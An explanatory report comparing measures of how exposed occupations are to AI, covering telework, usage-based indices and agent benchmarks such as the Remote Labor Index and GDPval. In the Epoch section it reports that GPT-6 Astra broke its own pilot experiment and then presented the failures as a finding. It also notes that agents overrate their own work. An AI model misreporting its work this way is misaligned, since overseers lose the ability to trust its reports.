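Some scores changed a lot. The score for paralegals rose from 0.53 to 0.86, while the score for court reporters fell from 0.96 to 0.21. AI has not become worse at turning speech into text since 2023, so the fall must come from the new instructions and models. One likely reason is that a court reporter has to sit through the hearing, which AI can't shorten. AI would therefore save the reporter little time, even if it could produce the whole transcript without a reporter. If so, a test based on time saved can miss automation in jobs that people do in real time.

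The new index also depends more heavily on whether a task is physical. Mouchel and colleagues compared it with Microsoft researchers' classification of tasks as physical or non-physical. With the 2023 labels, a randomly chosen non-physical task scores higher than a physical one about 82% of the time, counting ties as half. In the new versions, the figure is 87–92%. The team treats this as a sign of better measurement, but their instructions put mainly physical tasks in E0, so the increase partly shows that the models followed the instructions. The instructions also put a task in E0 if more than half of it depends on in-person interaction that a computer can't replace. As in the 2023 index, a high score could mean either assistance or automation.

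### Moravec's paradox and the break with older indices

Schaal tried to build an index that would not go out of date with each new model. The index starts from Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks easy for people are often hard for machines. One explanation is that people have had far longer to evolve good movement and perception than mathematics, so nearly everyone can pick up a cup but mathematical ability varies widely. Schaal therefore treats wide variation in human performance on a task as a sign that AI can learn it.

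The index also covers how much digital training data exists for the task, how much of the skill is tacit (hard to put into words), and whether the human brain still learns it more efficiently than AI does. Three language models scored each task from 0 to 2 on all four factors. An occupation's score is:

E = Σ w × ¼(PV + TK + DA + AG) ÷ Σ w

PV stands for performance variance, TK for tacit knowledge, DA for data abundance and AG for the algorithmic gap between brains and AI. The weight w is 2 for core tasks and 1 for the rest. The tacit-knowledge scores were negatively correlated with the other three, so averaging all four partly cancels out the differences each one measures.

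Online merchants and logistics analysts scored highest, while riggers and power-line installers were among the lowest. Under the theory, physical work loses points because handling objects varies little between people and the brain is good at it, not because the worker has only a laptop. The index is therefore meant to apply to robots as well as chatbots. It aims to measure automation, but the models were not asked whether a person would still be needed, and Schaal accepts that the 0–2 scale has no clear interpretation.

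The scores correlate at 0.72 with those of Eloundou and colleagues. Schaal takes this as support for having AI models rate tasks, since the instructions were completely different. The correlation does suggest that the ranking doesn't depend much on how the instructions are worded. But both indices used language models to rate the same kind of O*NET descriptions, so they could share mistakes. For example, one of Schaal's three models gave high scores to almost every occupation with "technician" in its title, which put pharmacy technicians among the five most exposed occupations.

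Schaal's index agrees much less with indices from before large language models, a relationship Schaal describes as "non-positive". In a regression that includes the older scores and the 2023 index together, occupations that Frey and Osborne or Felten had rated as more exposed tended to score lower on Schaal's index than occupations that were alike on the other scores. Webb's AI score, however, had a positive relationship with Schaal's index.

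Eloundou and colleagues found a similar difference between their index and older ones. After controlling for the other measures, they found that Frey and Osborne's scores and Webb's robot scores were negatively related to the new index, while Felten's scores were mostly unrelated to it. They attribute the negative results to the limited exposure of physical tasks to language models.

The older indices may still have been right about the technology they described. Frey and Osborne considered robots as well as software, and a forklift driver can be exposed to robots but not to software. But a list of jobs exposed to one kind of AI may fit the next kind badly. The match between remote-capable work and AI exposure could likewise weaken if robots improve faster than language models.

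### Scores built from records of use

By 2025, AI companies had enough records to measure what people used their models for. Massenkoff and McCrory's observed exposure, introduced earlier, is the best example. Mouchel and colleagues set out how it works. A task scores zero unless it appears at least 100 times in Anthropic's sample of work-related use and had an E1 or E2 label in the 2023 index. If it passes both tests:

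task score = ½ + ½ × share of use that is automated

Anthropic classifies some conversations as automated and others as assistance. It counts every request that other software sends to Claude as automated. Suppose a task appears in 600 work conversations, of which 30% are automated, and in 400 requests from other software. The automated share is (180 + 400) ÷ 1,000, or 58%, and the task scores 0.79. An occupation's score is the average of its tasks' scores, weighted by the estimated time each task takes.

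This is the only index here whose formula distinguishes automation from assistance, but the final score combines the two. An occupation where people use Claude for every task, always as an assistant, scores 0.5. So does one where they hand over half of the work completely and use Claude for nothing else. The index could also overstate automation because it treats all requests from other software as automation, even when a program uses Claude to draft replies that a person then approves.

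Observed exposure counts only tasks labeled E1 or E2, so the 2023 rule on in-person work also affects this usage-based measure. A task labeled E0 scores zero however often people use Claude for it, so observed exposure is not a fully independent check on the older index. Only 1,354 of 17,992 distinct tasks score above zero.

Microsoft's measure uses conversations with its Copilot assistant. According to BLS, Microsoft's researchers matched the conversations to broad O*NET work activities and accounted for how often the AI succeeded and whether it handled at least a moderate part of the activity. An activity can count towards the score whether the AI helps with it or carries it out. In 2025 the researchers added a classification of tasks as physical or non-physical, so this index includes that distinction too. The distinction matters because one work activity can cover very different tasks,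 such as the transactions of a casino cashier and those of an online merchant.

### The Bureau of Labor Statistics categories

In August 2026 the Bureau combined five of these measures to sort occupations into four categories, from low to very high exposure. It wanted to help people plan careers, not to forecast job losses.

| Source | What it scores | What marks down physical or in-person work |
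|---|---|---|
| Felten, Raj and Seamans | Abilities, using a survey | No explicit rule |
| Eloundou and colleagues | Tasks, using human raters and GPT-4 | The E0 label |
| Eisfeldt and three co-authors | Tasks, using GPT-3.5 | The same exposure framework |
| Anthropic | Tasks, using records of Claude use | Zero for tasks with an E0 label |
| Microsoft | Work activities, using records of Copilot use | A classification of tasks as physical or not |

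The Bureau converted each set of scores to percentile ranks, so a rank of 0.8 means an occupation scored higher than 80% of the others. It then took the median of the first three ranks, which are theoretical, and the median of the two based on use, and used a clustering algorithm to group occupations with similar pairs of medians.

Taking a median keeps one outlier from dominating, but the sources are not independent. If Felten's score puts an occupation at the 40th percentile and the other two theoretical scores put it at the 85th and 90th, the median is the 85th. Those two scores come from the same framework, so they will often agree and determine the median, even if they share a mistake. Anthropic's measure also depends on the 2023 labels, so three of the five sources draw on the work of Eloundou and colleagues.

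BLS acknowledges that the categories do not separate automation from assistance, and that the theoretical sources are based on AI no more capable than it was in mid-2023. The ranking therefore relies partly on what chatbots could do three years before BLS published it. The categories are also relative, so if AI improved equally at everything, no occupation would change category.

### OpenAI's framework

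In *The AI jobs transition framework*, a report for OpenAI, Richmond (2026) considers a job's exposure along with whether the work still needs a person and whether demand for that work would grow if it became cheaper.

The exposure part uses the 2023 labels but counts E2 tasks in full, the choice that gave the highest total in the comparison above, 74.1 million workers. GPT-5.4 then classified each occupation by whether it needs a person for physical, regulatory or relational reasons. For example, most of court reporters' tasks looked highly exposed in 2023, but in most jurisdictions the law still requires a person to certify the transcript.

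OpenAI's models estimated how much demand for an occupation's output would rise over two to three years if its price fell by 10%. Suppose AI cuts both the labour needed for each unit of output and the price by 10%. With a price elasticity of −1.5, customers buy 15% more and employment rises by 3.5% (1.15 × 0.9 = 1.035). With an elasticity of −0.5, they buy 5% more and employment falls by 5.5%.

Richmond accepts that these estimates are rough. The report calls them largely consistent with economic research, but it puts the elasticity for teachers at −0.3 to −0.45, while a study in Wisconsin found −0.72. The two estimates may not measure quite the same response.

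Richmond uses the three considerations to divide US jobs into four groups:

| Group | Share of jobs | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| High automation risk | 18% | Data entry clerks, telemarketers |
| Likely to reorganise | 24% | Lawyers, accountants |
| Could grow with AI | 12% | Tutors, personal financial advisers |
| Less immediate change | 46% | Electricians, roofers |

The examples come from OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026). OpenAI's *The AI Jobs Transition Framework for the EU* later adapted the same approach to EU member states.

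This framework goes further than the others in separating automation from assistance, because it counts a job as high risk only if AI could do much of it and people are not essential to the rest. It also helps distinguish between jobs that can be done remotely. A lawyer and a data entry clerk can both work from home, but only the lawyer needs a licence and takes legal responsibility for their advice.

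But the framework counts physical work against a high-risk rating twice. Physical tasks lower a job's exposure score, and a need for physical work then counts as a reason to keep a person. When more than one reason applies, Richmond gives the physical one priority. On-site jobs can therefore hardly reach the high-risk group, so finding mostly remote-capable jobs there would not show that they are easier to automate. Richmond's judgements about physical need are also debatable. Richmond assumes that teachers must be in the classroom, while Dingel and Neiman classed kindergarten teaching as teleworkable.

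Software developers, who are some of the best-known remote-capable workers, show how uncertain the groups are. Axios' *New AI jobs risk paper posits less doom and gloom* (2026) listed them on 16 April among the jobs that could grow because of AI. Nine days later, OpenAI gave them as an example of jobs likely to be reorganised, a group in which employment may fall. The difference between the two forecasts depends largely on an AI model's rough estimate of demand for software.

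Richmond checked the groups against work-related ChatGPT use and found it highest in the jobs at high automation risk, where the tasks that people were using ChatGPT for made up 23.8% of working time. The share was 22.7% in the jobs that could grow with AI, so ChatGPT use barely distinguishes the jobs that OpenAI thinks AI might automate from those it thinks AI might expand. In the jobs with less immediate change, the share was 6.4%. That figure is low partly because use counts only for tasks that the 2023 labels treat as exposed.

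## How closely the rankings agree

Rankings of occupations by remote work and by AI exposure both tend to put office work near the top and manual work near the bottom. In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) compared the two rankings across 683 detailed occupations. They measured remote work by the share of job advertisements in 2021 and 2022 that offered at least one remote day a week, using data from Hansen and colleagues, and AI exposure by the 2023 index of Eloundou and colleagues. The rank correlation was 0.77, where 1 would mean that both rankings had the same order and 0 that the two orders were unrelated. Software developers, accountants and management consultants ranked near the top of both lists, and electricians, janitors and construction labourers ranked near the bottom.

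### What a correlation of 0.77 means

Another way to describe the agreement is to pick two occupations at random and check whether both lists put them in the same order. If the two scores follow a joint normal distribution (a bell curve in two dimensions), the rank correlation gives the answer:

r = 2 × sin(π × 0.77 ÷ 6) = 0.78

share of pairs in opposite orders = arccos(r) ÷ π = 21%

About one pair in five, or nearly 50,000 of the 232,903 possible pairs, is therefore in the wrong order. The real scores are not quite so regular, and their ordinary correlation of about 0.71 would put the share at 25%. A fair estimate is between a fifth and a quarter.

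Most of the reversed pairs will be occupations with similar ranks, and hardly any will be as far apart as software developers and roofers. But the lists also differ at the top. On the same assumption, about a third of the occupations in the top quarter for remote work fall outside the top quarter for AI exposure.

Other comparisons with the 2023 index help show whether 0.77 is high. Yu (2026), in *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?*, compared the index with Felten's ability-based measure of AI exposure. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño (2026), in *The Delegation Divide*, compared it with their own index of how much of each O*NET task a person could hand to an AI agent. Mouchel and colleagues compared it with observed exposure, Anthropic's measure based on Claude use.

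| Measure compared with the 2023 AI index | Rank correlation | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Work that people could hand to an AI agent | 0.95 | Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño |
| Felten's AI exposure | 0.85 | Yu |
| Job advertisements offering remote work | 0.77 | Lambert and Schindler |
| Observed exposure | 0.70 | Mouchel and colleagues |

Remote job advertisements agree with the AI index almost as well as another AI index does, and better than records of Claude use do. The second result is surprising because observed exposure, the measure based on those records, uses the 2023 labels in its formula. But it gives most tasks a score of zero, so it ranks the many occupations where people use Claude little poorly. The comparisons also cover slightly different occupations. Lambert and Schindler left out five groups, including teachers, police and farm workers.

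### Telework and complementarity

In the preliminary draft *Remote Work and AI*, Gallacher (2024) examined whether AI is more likely to replace than to help workers whose jobs can be done from home. The draft combines Dingel and Neiman's telework classification, Felten's measure of AI exposure and the International Monetary Fund's measure of *complementarity*. *Experimental Estimates of Potential Artificial Intelligence Occupational Exposure in Canada* (2024) illustrates complementarity with judges and medical professionals. AI is more likely to assist them because their decisions are so important, and their mistakes so serious, that a person may have to make the final decision.

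Across 646 US occupations, those more exposed to AI were much more likely to be teleworkable. Gallacher's estimates imply that an occupation with an exposure score of 0, around the average, had a 24% chance of being teleworkable. At a score of 1 the chance was 73%, and at −1 it was 4%.

Among occupations with the same AI exposure, Gallacher found that the more complementary ones were less likely to be teleworkable, though complementarity on its own had no clear relationship with telework. At an exposure score of 1, the chance of being teleworkable falls from 79% to 72% as complementarity rises from 0.5 to 0.6, on a scale that runs from about 0.3 to 0.8. Gallacher suggests customer service as an example of remote work that AI might take over completely, and surgery as an example of on-site work where AI might help with diagnosis and planning.

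If this is right, a telework measure adds a little information to an exposure score. Between two equally exposed jobs, AI would be more likely to automate the one that people can do from home.

The evidence for this is thin, though. The pattern is clearest across detailed occupations. Industries and cities with more telework had *higher* complementarity for a given level of AI exposure, but that relationship disappeared when Gallacher controlled for pay. The complementarity measure also draws on O*NET's ratings of working conditions, which Dingel and Neiman use in many of their rules for classifying telework. A job that people have to do in person may therefore score high on complementarity and low on telework just because the two measures share inputs. Richard Baldwin and Toshihiro Okubo found signs of the opposite relationship in Japan during the pandemic, though they used a measure of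 automation that predates generative AI.

The positive link between telework and AI exposure is much more consistent. Exposure alone accounts for 75% of the variation in telework across 22 broad occupational groups, 72% across 247 industries and 81% across 396 cities, and Gallacher found the same pattern across states and demographic groups. But the two measures often agree more closely on averages than on individual occupations. For example, a city with many office jobs will score high on both measures, regardless of which of those jobs AI can do.

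Gallacher also found that AI exposure, complementarity and telework together accounted for only about 1% of the variation in occupations' job growth between 2022 and 2023. ChatGPT had come out in November 2022, so it was too early to expect AI to have had much effect on employment.

### Lawyers, receptionists and other exceptions

Lawyers can do much of their work remotely but are less exposed to AI than that would suggest. Receptionists are fairly exposed to AI but usually have to be on site. The way the measures combine a job's tasks explains much of both mismatches.

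The job-advertisement measure requires only one day a week at home, so a lawyer who spends Monday in court and drafts contracts at home on Friday counts in full. The AI index averages across all of the lawyer's tasks. Drafting would probably get full credit, negotiating a contract gets half, and appearing in court probably gets none because it depends so much on dealing with people in person.

A single task can decide where a receptionist works. AI could help with bookings, messages and routine questions, and each of these raises the job's average exposure to AI. But someone has to be at the front desk when a visitor arrives, so the employer is unlikely to offer even one day at home, however little time greeting visitors takes. The job could still be at risk, because if an AI agent took over the calls and bookings, the employer might ask someone with other duties to greet visitors.

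Teachers would probably have been exceptions too if Lambert and Schindler had included them. *Experimental Estimates of Potential Artificial Intelligence Occupational Exposure in Canada* puts education among the more exposed industries, but schools rarely offer remote jobs, at least for kindergarten teachers. Farm workers presumably rank low on both lists, so leaving out all five groups could have raised or lowered the correlation.

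Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño's index helps explain what limits AI in jobs that people can do from home. They had two of Anthropic's Claude models rate 18,796 O*NET tasks by what publicly available agents could do in October 2026, and note any barriers to handing the whole task to an agent. In manual and service occupations, the main barrier was physical and affected 72% to 94% of the work. Among professionals, a group that includes lawyers, 45% of the work needed a person for reasons of law, licensing or liability, and 50% depended on personal trust, care or persuasion. For clerical workers, the figures were 11% and 18%.

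Access was the most common barrier in office work. Between 64% and 74% of the work depended on systems, data or places that an agent could not normally reach. Employers solve most of this problem for people working from home by giving them a laptop and a login, so there is no reason for telework measures to count it. An employer could give an agent a login too, which makes access a less durable barrier than the need for a lawyer's licence.

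### How much of the agreement is built in

Two measures can agree because they use the same data, as many of these do. Dingel and Neiman's rules, Felten's scores and the 2023 index all rely on O*NET. If O*NET describes an occupation badly, several measures may misplace it in the same direction. Yu warns that the two AI measures, though they agree, are not wholly independent sources.

The correlation of 0.95 in the table has the same problem. The two indices it compares both rely heavily on language models' ratings of O*NET tasks so, as with Schaal's index, they may share mistakes. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño had expected their index to differ more from the older one, because AI taking over a task is different from AI speeding it up. A chatbot saves a bookkeeper little time checking a bank statement against the ledger, for example, but an agent with access to both could do the whole job.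 The two researchers wrote in advance that a correlation above 0.80 would mean their index added little beyond exposure. The high correlation could also mean that the work AI can speed up is mostly the work it can take over.

Lambert and Schindler's figure of 0.77 is less vulnerable to this problem, because Hansen and colleagues took their measure from job advertisements. The figure's weakness is that physical work scores low on both measures. Roofers can't mend roofs from home, and the raters were instructed to give such work no AI exposure, so the two measures were bound to agree about roofers.

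Yu's study gives an idea of how much this distinction could explain. Yu scored the working conditions of 754 occupations by combining 21 O*NET ratings of hazards, dirt, noise, repetition and lack of discretion. A higher score means worse conditions. Several of the ratings, such as outdoor work and protective equipment, also appear in Dingel and Neiman's rules.

Occupations with more AI exposure had better conditions. An increase of one standard deviation in the 2023 index went with a conditions score 0.67 standard deviations lower, where lower scores mean better conditions. The difference fell to 0.35 when Yu compared only occupations in the same broad family. It fell to 0.09 when Yu also adjusted for how much climbing, kneeling, bending and standing each job involved, using a slightly smaller sample. After a further adjustment for pay and training, it was no longer distinguishable from zero.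 With Felten's measure, the difference fell from 0.79 to 0.19 but remained distinguishable from zero.

Yu did not run the same test on telework. But if physical demands explain most of the link between AI exposure and working conditions, they may also explain much of the link between AI exposure and telework. Better robots could then weaken the agreement between the rankings, since Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño's index has a correlation of −0.74 with Webb's scores for exposure to robots.

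### Offshorability and AI exposure

The match with offshorability appears to be much weaker. In *Towards the Terminator Economy*, Colombo, Mercorio and colleagues (2024) had three small language models rate from 1 to 5 how well AI could perform each O*NET task. The ratings covered image processing and robots as well as language models. They had a positive, statistically significant correlation with Daron Acemoglu and David Autor's 2011 offshorability index, but it was much lower than their correlation with Felten's AI exposure.

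One likely reason is that offshorability has little to do with skill, at least on Blinder's scores, which were almost unrelated to education. AI exposure is closely related to skill. In Colombo and colleagues' most exposed third of US employment, 88% of the jobs were high-skill. Blinder's scores would probably also match the 2023 index poorly because he rated welders and factory assemblers as offshorable, while the index gives physical tasks no exposure.

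### Agreement among office jobs

A government deciding which workers to help retrain needs to know which office jobs AI is likely to affect most. A correlation across all occupations is a poor guide to that, because it also reflects obvious differences, such as programmers being more exposed to chatbots than roofers are.

Suppose both lists put the same half of occupations, the office jobs, above the other half, but the order within each half is random. An office job's rank among office jobs on one list would not predict its rank among them on the other, yet the rank correlation across all occupations would still be 0.75, almost as high as the 0.77 that Lambert and Schindler found.

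Even if the relationship is equally strong all the way up the scale, as the earlier calculation assumed, the lists would agree less closely about office jobs, because those jobs differ less from one another. Among the half of occupations best suited to remote work, the ordinary correlation would fall from 0.78 to 0.61, and the lists would put about three in ten pairs of occupations in opposite orders, instead of two in ten.

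The overall correlation of 0.77 is therefore compatible with a correlation among office jobs of anywhere from almost zero to about 0.6. The bottom of that range is unrealistic because it would require both lists to have the same occupations in their upper halves. Some occupations, such as receptionists, are in the upper half of one list and the lower half of the other, which lowers the overall correlation. For it still to be 0.77, the lists must agree to some extent within the halves.

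Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño's ratings show how much desk jobs can differ. In each of the groups below, they estimated that an agent could do at least a substantial part of every task, but the share of the work that it could do completely varied more than tenfold:

| Occupational group | Share of work an agent could do completely |
|---|---|
| Coding and proofreading clerks | 68% |
| Contact centre salespeople | 43% |
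| Payroll clerks | 16% |
| Database designers and administrators | 6% |

People can do all four kinds of work from home, so location can't explain the differences. The exact percentages are uncertain because raters disagree about when a person still needs to check the result. In a separate check of 300 tasks from across the economy, human raters thought an agent could do 50 completely, but the models' combined rating put 42 of those one level lower.

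Repetitiveness, the other half of Bloom's warning about remote jobs, doesn't seem to explain AI exposure either. Within broad occupational families, Yu found that more exposed occupations were slightly less repetitive, though the difference was too small to be sure of. But Yu's measure of repetition includes repeated physical movements and keeping pace with a machine, so it can't show whether repetitive desk work is more exposed than other desk work.

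## What AI can do: remote projects, radiology and driving

Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño's percentages, like most exposure scores, are judgements based on written descriptions of tasks. Other researchers have given AI agents whole pieces of work and compared the results with professionals' work. By the end of 2026, being remote-capable was neither enough to make work automatable nor necessary for it. Agents still failed at many tasks that people can do from home, and AI could do some work that has to happen in a particular place.

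### How the Remote Labor Index works

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, tested agents on 240 projects, mostly jobs that freelancers had already done for clients. Each project consists of a brief, the files needed for the work and the professional's finished version. The agent gets the brief and the files and has to deliver the work without asking questions.

*What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) describes three of the projects. One is to make a 3D model and five animations of a set of earbuds from photographs, which took the freelancer 60 hours. Another is to arrange "Singing in the Rain" for a particular list of instruments (30 hours), and the third is to show several ways of furnishing an apartment (22 hours).

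To find the projects, Mazeika's team started with Upwork's 64 categories of work and kept 43 that suited a standard test. They advertised in each category and bought samples of past work for an average of $41. After several rounds of review and some additions from elsewhere online, they had 240 projects in 23 categories, including video, graphic design, architecture and game development. Professionals had taken a median of 11.5 hours per project and charged a median of $200. A few large projects raise the averages to 28.9 hours and $633.

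The team required that a person could do every project without physical labour. They also left out a good deal of remote work:

| Work left out | Reason | Likely effect on agents' scores |
|---|---|---|
| Tutoring and other work with clients | The worker has to deal with the client | Raises them |
| Project management | It requires a team | Raises them |
| Search engine optimisation | Results take time to appear | Unclear |
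| Most legal work | Privacy | Unclear |
| Content writing | AI could already do many of the projects | Lowers them |
| Desktop and back-end software | Evaluators view all the work in a web browser | Probably lowers them |

The effects in the last column are rough guesses, but some would raise an agent's score and others would lower it. The score is therefore not an estimate of how much of all remote work the agent can do. The index is also skewed towards pictures, video and sound because everything has to be viewable in a browser.

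Three human evaluators compare the agent's work on each project with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it. Each evaluator takes about 11 minutes. The team had earlier tried detailed checklists, but a design could satisfy every item and still look amateurish. The *automation rate* is the share of projects on which the evaluators judge the agent's work at least as good as the professional's.

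Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but two people who each rejected 97.5% of the work at random would agree about 95% of the time. Their other checks are more reassuring. They re-examined everything the evaluators had accepted, and when two of them rechecked 50 projects, they found no work that evaluators had wrongly rejected. A sample of 50 can't rule out an error rate of up to 5.8%, so the first scores were clearly low but not exact.

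### From 6 projects to 99

In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, completed 2.5% of the projects to a professional standard. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the model of that name scored 41.3% in November 2026. Two other leading models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, scored about 21%. The leaderboard in Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* gives the best scores in between:

| Date | Best agent | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
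|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

The rise took a little longer than the gap between these dates, since Manus had produced most of its work in June 2025. Some of the rise came from giving agents more time and better tools. In the first round, agents using the team's own desktop environment normally had an hour per project and little of the relevant software. Brand and Burnham suspected that this had lowered the scores. But when the team added software and allowed much more time, Claude Opus 4.5 still scored only 3.75%.

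The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes the more generous conditions of July 2026. Agents had up to 24 hours and more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent reviewed each piece of work and sent it back for revision. Under these conditions, Fable 5 scored nearly twice as high as Opus 4.8, so the model mattered too. Fable 5 had a larger budget, $150 per project instead of $50, but mainly because it cost more to run.

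An agent that can complete a project isn't necessarily cheaper than a professional. If every attempt by Fable 5 had used its full budget, each acceptable result would have cost about $950, compared with the professionals' average of $633. Many attempts must have cost less than the full budget, but a client would also have had to pay someone to find the one result in six that was good enough.

People could do all 240 projects from home throughout this period, so remoteness can't explain why Fable 5.2 completed 99 of them and failed at the other 141, or why the best score rose so fast.

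### Which projects agents complete

There were too few early successes for a separate score for each type of work to mean much, but the examples show some patterns. Mazeika and colleagues found that agents did well at making sound effects for a retro video game, separating vocals from backing music, designing logos and advertisements, writing reports, and coding interactive charts.

Agents often failed at architecture, game development and websites, where they had to check their work by looking at it or trying it out. One delivered an eight-second video instead of an eight-minute one. Another drew a house whose appearance changed from one view to the next. Evaluators found poor quality in 45.6% of the work, missing parts in 35.7% and corrupted files in 17.6%. Some work had more than one of these problems.

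The early successes were also cheaper than average. Manus's six were worth $1,720, or about $290 each, compared with an average of $633 across all the projects. By July 2026, with more successes to analyse, the Center for AI Safety found that success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as projects took people longer. These later results don't support the idea that agents could handle only small jobs.

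So the time a project takes a person is also a poor guide to what AI can do, at least across such varied work. Agents still couldn't transcribe music or play-test a real-time game, which a skilled person can do quickly, but in minutes they finished some digital art and coding that would have taken a person hours.

Even the best work in July often fell short on close inspection. One client wanted an engagement ring redesigned around a stone of a different shape. Fable 5's version was far better than earlier attempts, but the prongs that held the stone looked crude. In another project, GPT-5.5 had to model a redesigned bathroom in 3D and produce realistic pictures of it. It delivered an attractive picture from an image generator and a malformed model that didn't match the picture.

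A client would have to open the 3D file to catch that. The Center's team built an AI judge for this kind of inspection and calibrated it on older models. It then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.3% for human evaluators, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.3%. It ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it's useful for comparing them. But an employer who used it to approve finished projects would have accepted a lot of bad work.

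### Office documents and research

AI does much better at some other remote work. For *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI had professionals with an average of 14 years' experience write tasks based on their own jobs. The tasks cover 44 occupations that involve a lot of digital work, in the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP. In one task, an account manager prepares a quote for medical equipment. In another, a supervisor at an investigation firm writes up an insurance claim from two field reports.

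Experts compare the AI's work with a professional's and say which they prefer. The best models were already approaching the professionals' quality in October 2025. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro's work won 60% of the comparisons and tied another 14%, for a total of 74%. Brand and Burnham compared the best scores that month on GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and APEX-Agents, a third test of computer-based work:

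| Test | Type of work | Average time for a person | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | Mostly visual and audio projects | 29 hours | 4% |
| APEX-Agents | Investment banking, consulting and corporate law | 2 hours | 30% |
| GDPval | Mostly research and writing | 7 hours | 74% |

A person could do all of this work from home, yet the best scores range from 4% to 74%. The scores aren't strictly comparable, because the tests use different marking standards and the APEX-Agents tasks were revised to make them harder for AI. Still, differences in marking alone are unlikely to explain such a large gap. Brand and Burnham attribute the low scores on the Remote Labor Index partly to AI's general weakness with images, sound and video. GDPval mostly requires text, spreadsheets and slides.

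A score of 74% on GDPval covers tasks that come with complete instructions and whatever files the worker needs, so it does not mean that AI could do 74% of these jobs. In an office, someone first has to find out what the client wants, which files are current and what company policy allows. About 5% of the tasks are also easier in hindsight. One requires a forward-looking analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025, and a model with internet access can now look up what happened.

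Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, tested AI agents on tasks from their own research organisation, Epoch AI, to make the test closer to ordinary employment. The agents had to gather much of the context themselves. In October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the requirements Epoch would set for an employee. That was not enough for any of the tasks, because a person would still have had to find and fix the mistakes.

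The agents were better at coding and data analysis than at work that required judgement. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models, it set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphics to follow, but still produced a chart too cluttered to read easily.

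In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the two in the title, and none met the standard for an employee. These results come from one small organisation with its own tastes. Hong and her co-authors removed basic chart-making from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right the first time, and Epoch now partly automates it. The Remote Labor Index left out content writing for a similar reason, so neither test fully counts what AI already does well.

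### Radiology

Blinder assumed that very few American doctors' jobs would ever be done from abroad. He cited work by Frank Levy and Kyoung-Hee Yu, who regarded the offshoring of radiology as an urban myth, even though radiology seems easy to offshore or automate with AI because a scan is a digital file.

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, said that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought AI would read scans better than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten. By 2025, US regulators had cleared hundreds of AI tools for radiology, but most did one narrow job, such as flagging a possible stroke so that a doctor would look at that scan first.

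The *New York Times* reported in May 2025 that the Mayo Clinic, which uses AI extensively, employed 55% more radiologists than when Hinton made his forecast in 2016. Hinton told the newspaper that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. Mayo is one hospital group and can't represent the whole profession, but it is the kind of employer where one would expect AI to have replaced radiologists first.

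This growth in employment is weak evidence about how well AI reads scans. Hospitals may need more radiologists because they take more scans, even if software speeds up each reading. Radiologists also advise other doctors and carry out procedures, and they are legally responsible for their reports. Hinton's forecast generalized from one task to a whole occupation, as many readers of exposure scores do.

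Hospitals also have good reasons to adopt AI slowly. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that safety concerns delay the use of AI wherever mistakes have serious consequences. Their example is a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

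Mistakes in radiology can also take a long time to discover. A client can see immediately that a logo is ugly, but a hospital may not learn for months that software missed a small tumour. The Remote Labor Index couldn't include work whose mistakes take that long to notice, because evaluators have to be able to judge each project right away.

### Driverless taxis

Blinder used taxi driving as an example of a service that nobody can deliver electronically from far away. The telework rules and the 2023 AI exposure index also rate such work lower, so by all these measures taxi drivers would seem safe from AI.

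But Waymo, a company owned by Alphabet, carries paying passengers in driverless cars in several American cities. In April 2025 Alphabet reported more than 250,000 paid trips a week, and Waymo has since expanded to more cities. Those trips are still a small share of all taxi and ride-hailing trips, so Waymo hasn't replaced most drivers. Even so, it shows that AI can automate work that can't be done remotely.

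Blinder was judging whether a taxi driver could work from somewhere else, so he wasn't wrong about taxis. Waymo puts the sensors and the computer in the car, so the work still happens on the street but no person has to be there to do it.

When the software can't determine how to proceed, perhaps because a lorry is blocking the lane, the car sends a request to a remote support worker. The worker looks at the camera images and answers a question or suggests a route, and the software continues to drive. Waymo told a US Senate committee in February 2026 that some of these workers were in the Philippines. Automating driving has therefore created a little offshored work in an occupation that Blinder thought could not be offshored.

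How much labour this saves depends on how much help the cars need. Suppose a company has 1,000 cars on the road and each needs one minute of help an hour. That would keep about 17 support workers busy. If each car needed help for half of every hour, the company would need 500 workers and would have automated much less of the job.

Other physical work may also become easier to automate. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% on a test of controlling simulated robots, up from 27.6% for Fable 5.1. Robots have much less room for error in real kitchens and on building sites than in a simulation, so a high score doesn't mean that cooks or roofers are about to be replaced. But the result does make it risky to assume that on-site work is safe from automation.

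### Clear instructions and quick checks

AI's success at a task may depend less on where the work is done than on how easily someone can check it. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. A task is verifiable if there is a reliable way to tell whether the result is right, such as running tests on code. Verifiable tasks suit reinforcement learning, and they let an agent find and fix its own mistakes as it works.

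The remote projects give some support to this. Mazeika and colleagues traced many failures to agents' inability to check their work, especially when checking meant looking at a building or playing a game. The Center for AI Safety found that agents tended to overrate their own work and that results improved when a second agent reviewed it.
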